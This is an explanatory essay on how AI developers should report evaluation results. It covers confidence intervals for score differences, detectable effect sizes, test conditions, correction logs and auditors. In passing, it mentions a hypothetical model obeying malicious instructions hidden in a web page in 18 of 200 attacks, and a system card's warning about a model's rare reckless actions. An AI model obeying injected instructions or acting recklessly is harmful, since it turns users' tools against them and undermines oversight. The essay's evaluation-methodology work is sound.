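Each proposal covers part of what a reader of the table for Models A and B would need. The list below combines them.

| What to disclose | The omission it guards against | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Every test run, with reasons for leaving any out | Publishing only the tests a model won | Medical trial registries |
| The exact model version and its safeguards | Advertising a score that belongs to a different version | STREAM, ISED |
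| The number of questions, attempts and runs | Passing off the best of several tries as a single try | STREAM |
| Confidence intervals, including one for each difference | Presenting a lead that could be chance | Miller, ISED, NIST |
| Prompts, tools and computing budget for each model | Giving one model better conditions than another | STREAM, the International Network |
| Who produced each score | Mixing a developer's own tests with copied figures | Audit Cards, Evaluation Cards |
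| The human or AI comparator, and how many people were in it | Beating "experts" who were few, unsuitable or rushed | STREAM |
| The smallest effect a test could have detected | Treating a weak test as proof of safety | Miller |
| A dated log of corrections | Changing a figure without telling anyone who quoted it | EvalCards |

Most of these facts are already in the developer's records. Some are harder to define or more expensive to produce than they look.

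### Which tests to list

Developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and readers don't need thousands of those results. Anthropic had to make a similar choice about what to report in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, every result in the card comes from the final version with its safeguards on. A workable rule would be to disclose every test of the final version, plus the number of other versions the developer considered releasing. With that number, readers of the Llama 4 announcement would have known how many variants Meta had tried.

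The reason for leaving out a test can be short, such as "saturated" or "the marking software failed". A developer can also acknowledge a test without describing it. In a sample report written to illustrate STREAM, the fictional developer discloses that it ran 12 internal tests too sensitive to publish, and states what it concluded from them.

Developers also change tests while running them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers who adjust their method to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. If Model A's developer tried twenty prompts and kept the best, the record would include this.

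A developer could still omit a test with embarrassing results, but this would be harder if it had given an outside body a dated list of planned tests before running them. If that list is public, readers can also see which results are missing and have good reason to suspect they are bad.

The list could give only the subject and date of any test that isn't a well-known benchmark, and someone other than the developer could keep the questions, so that the developer can't train its model for the tests. ISED recommends that impartial outside bodies withhold part of every benchmark dataset. A tester can then compare a model's scores on the public and withheld questions.

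That comparison will detect only heavy contamination. With 500 public and 500 private questions and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap would have to be about seven points to be detected 80% of the time. If Model A had memorised 50 of the public questions, as in the earlier example, its public score would be only about two points too high.

### Margins for differences

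Giving a confidence interval for each score leaves readers to work out whether two scores really differ. Many will check whether the intervals overlap. ISED uses this check in an example where one model gets 83 questions out of 100 right and another gets 87. The check gives the right answer there but is too strict in general.

Developers who compare two scores should print the interval for the difference between them. In the STREAM paper's invented results, a model scores 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and human experts score 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The experts lead by 14.7 points, and if the two results are independent, the interval for that lead runs from about 3 to 26 points, which excludes zero. A reader who saw only the separate intervals might conclude that the model could be as good as the experts, because those intervals overlap slightly. When two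 models answer the same questions, developers should calculate the interval for the difference from the question-by-question results.

Cost is a weak objection here, because a developer can calculate the interval from answers it already has. Making the interval narrower does cost money, and NIST notes that running each question more times helps. But the benefit soon runs out. Suppose half of the variation in Model A's results comes from run-to-run luck and half from differences between questions:

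| Runs of the 500 questions | 95% margin around 82% |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points |
| 5 | ±2.6 points |
| Unlimited | ±2.4 points |

After about five runs, the developer would do better to spend its money on new questions than on more runs. It can also get more precise estimates from the same answers by using a statistical model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated the questions' difficulty along with the models' performance. Their estimates were more precise than simple averages, but the method relies on more assumptions, which the developer would need to disclose.

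### What a negative result could have missed

A developer that reports no difference, or no added risk, should say how large an effect it could have found. There is a simple rule for this:

smallest effect detected 80% of the time ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The smallest true difference a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. If Model A got 30 questions right that Model B got wrong, and Model B got 20 right that Model A got wrong, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the test can reliably detect a true difference of about four points. Finding no clear winner therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good.

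The same calculation matters for interpreting the trial by Hong and colleagues of beginners doing virus laboratory work. Each group had about 77 people, and 6.6% of those without AI finished the core tasks. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, AI would have had to raise that figure to about 22%, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

Uplift studies are experiments that compare people with and without AI, and official guidance on them is still at an early stage. NIST announced a draft for public comment in November 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*) and is accepting responses until 22 February 2027.

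### Conditions for every model in the table

Testing two models under identical conditions isn't always fair, because a prompt that suits one may work poorly for the other. The International Network wants testers to mark all answers in the same way, but accepts that models may need different prompts if the aim is to find out what each can do. A developer can therefore choose between identical conditions and the best conditions for each model, as long as it reports which it used.

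STREAM's sample report presents test conditions well. Its fictional model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software built around it, and 63.7% with that software, more computing and the best of five tries. All three scores are in one table, so readers can see that the conditions account for 16.4 points. A similar table for Grok 3 would have put "64 answers" beside xAI's score and "one answer" beside OpenAI's.

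Testing every rival model can be expensive, and a developer may not have access to all of them. The developer can reasonably copy a rival model's published score if it labels the score as copied and either gives the original test conditions or says they are unknown.

A report should explain its human comparators just as fully. Under STREAM, it must give the number of people, their qualifications, and the time and resources they had. For full marks, it must also explain how the testers recruited and motivated them. Experts who have ten minutes and no reason to try will score badly, which makes the model look better and possibly more dangerous than it is. A small sample also makes the experts' average less precise. In STREAM's sample report, that average has a margin of about ten points with 15 people, and the margin would be at least 1.7 times as wide with five.

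### Where to put bad news

A developer could disclose everything on the list and still mislead most readers by putting it deep in a long document. McCaslin and colleagues require all the information to be in one document, which stops a developer from scattering it across several, but that document could still be a 200-page system card. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

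The summary of an evaluation report should include regressions and other adverse results, in the same units as the gains. A developer could include every regression at least as large as the smallest gain it mentions. If it advertises a two-point improvement in coding, it should also mention a four-point decline in resisting attacks.

Reporting one change in relative terms and another in percentage points can distort the comparison between them. Suppose a new model's coding errors fall from 20% to 10%, and the share of attacks that succeed against it rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. A developer could write that coding errors halved while resistance to attacks fell by 0.2 percentage points. In relative terms, however, the success rate of attacks doubled. The report should use the same units for both changes and also give all four percentages, so that neither change looks bigger than it is.

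A summary that gives an average should also give the worst result, which the average can hide. When Dhar and colleagues filled in an EvalCard for OLMo 2, an open model, the developer's documents gave only an average safety score across six datasets. Readers couldn't tell whether the model did about equally well on all six or very badly on one.

In the introduction to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned yet by essentially all available measures. It then warns that the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning, and it opens the alignment chapter with a section on reckless actions. Anthropic is right to make these warnings prominent, but the introduction gives no rates that would let readers weigh the improvement against the danger.

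### The table for Models A and B, rewritten

In the original release announcement, readers saw only this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 82% | 80% |

Suppose that the developer had run ten coding tests, of which each model won five. It had also tried 200 times to make Model A obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Model A obeyed 18 times, and its predecessor had obeyed 10 times. A fuller table would look like this:

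| | Model A | Comparator | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test, 500 questions | 82% correct | Model B: 80% correct | 2 points better (0.8 worse to 4.8 better) |
| All ten coding tests | Won five | Model B: won five | Neither model won more tests |
| Hidden instructions obeyed, 200 attacks | 9% | Previous version: 5% | 4 points worse (9 worse to 1 better) |

A note under the table could cover the rest:

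> Neither model is clearly better at coding. The developer ran all the tests itself in March. On the 500-question test, it gave each model one attempt per question, with the same prompt and computing budget. Model A is the version on sale, with its usual safeguards. Model B is the version its maker released in February. Model A solved 30 questions that Model B missed, and Model B solved 20 that Model A missed. The test could reliably detect a difference of about four points. The developer chose eleven coding tests before seeing any results and dropped one because its marking software failed. The data file has the scores for the other ten. Model A may be worse than its predecessor at ignoring hidden instructions. It leaked no private data in 200 attempts, so its true leak rate could be as high as 1.5%. No human took the tests. This report had no corrections as of 1 April.

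The note is about 150 words long, so length is a poor reason to leave it out of an announcement. Specialists would want more detail, such as the full prompts, which the developer can put in the system card or the data file.

A stronger objection is commercial, since the original table seemed to show that Model A was better and the new one doesn't. A developer that believes its model is two points better can run a larger test. If the two models kept disagreeing as often as they did on the first 500 questions, a test of about 2,000 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference. Disclosing margins would then encourage better testing as well as more honest reporting.

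The regression on hidden instructions is also within the margin of error, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The developer should still report it, because it reported a coding lead that was just as uncertain. Readers can see from the interval that the true failure rate may have risen by as much as nine points.

### Correcting a published report

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and added a dated list of corrections the next day. One correction removed a quotation that the card had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had already used the quotation could find out that it was misattributed.

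Another entry is less useful. Anthropic states that it corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, to match the group's latest report, but it doesn't say what the findings were before or how they changed. A better log would give the old and new wording or figures.

Outsiders also need a way to get errors corrected. Dhar and colleagues recommend an online form for challenging a claim, a named team that must respond, and published deadlines. They found no structured procedure of this kind in the documents they examined for any of the three models.

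### Withheld details and outside auditors

A public report can't include everything, because some details would help people misuse a model. ISED suggests deciding what to share based on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the results, while trusted bodies such as governments could get more sensitive information under suitable controls. A model's developer might need full details of its weaknesses to fix them.

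McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks, but they add a check for the public. The developer must confirm that it gave the detail to an independent body, and that body must provide a statement about it. This works well for the content of dangerous questions, but it shouldn't extend to the number of questions or the size of the human sample, which are of little use to an attacker.

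An outside auditor could also check for missing tests, which readers of a public report can't do. It would need access to the developer's full testing records, not only the results the developer chose to hand over, so that it could compare them with the published list. The auditor could then state whether anything left out would change the report's conclusions.

Readers would also need to know who chose the auditor, who paid it and whether the developer could edit its statement. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of 20 evaluation reports gave details on topics such as selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly described the people who provided human baselines rather than the main testers. Auditors' access to private models is usually voluntary, so an auditor that criticises a developer may worry about being refused access in future.

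This kind of audit would be too expensive to do for every release. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and likely impact, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that extra reporting could burden small organisations. A university releasing a small model could reasonably publish just a table and a short note, while a company whose model might help someone make a weapon should also pay for an auditor.

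Some developers may treat the list as a box-ticking exercise. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding vague questions. For instance, they suggest asking whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. They accept that a report can still get full marks when the tests are bad. Any disclosure rule has this limit, but readers can at least see that a test is bad if the developer has described it properly.

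### Which items have evidence behind them

Nobody has yet shown that any of these formats helps readers reach more accurate conclusions. Dhar and colleagues say the usefulness of their own form remains to be established. They propose testing short and long versions on the people who would use them, and measuring how much work each version takes to write.

Evaluation reports should disclose uncertainty intervals, the number of attempts the model was allowed and the smallest effect the evaluation could detect, because these affect what the results show, however readers interpret them. For example, a score of 82% means something different if the model had five tries instead of one. It is unknown whether most readers would use a printed interval correctly, which is a reason to add a plain sentence such as "neither model is clearly better".

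Cases such as Llama 4 Maverick and o3 support disclosing the model version and test conditions. They show that omitting these details can matter a great deal, but they don't show how often it does.

Evidence for listing every test comes mainly from medicine, where reporting improved after trial registration became common, though other changes may have contributed. The evidence for displaying context prominently is also indirect. The Facebook vaccine study suggests that headlines reach many people who never see the context, but nobody has tested this with system cards. The evidence for naming who produced each score is mixed. Outside scores often differ from developers' own, but the search for inflated scores found no clear pattern.

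The case for including the correction log and the description of human comparators rests mostly on argument. Both take little effort to report once the developer has done the work, so they don't need much evidence to be worth including. A full outside audit costs much more, so developers and regulators should try it on a few releases before requiring it for all of them.
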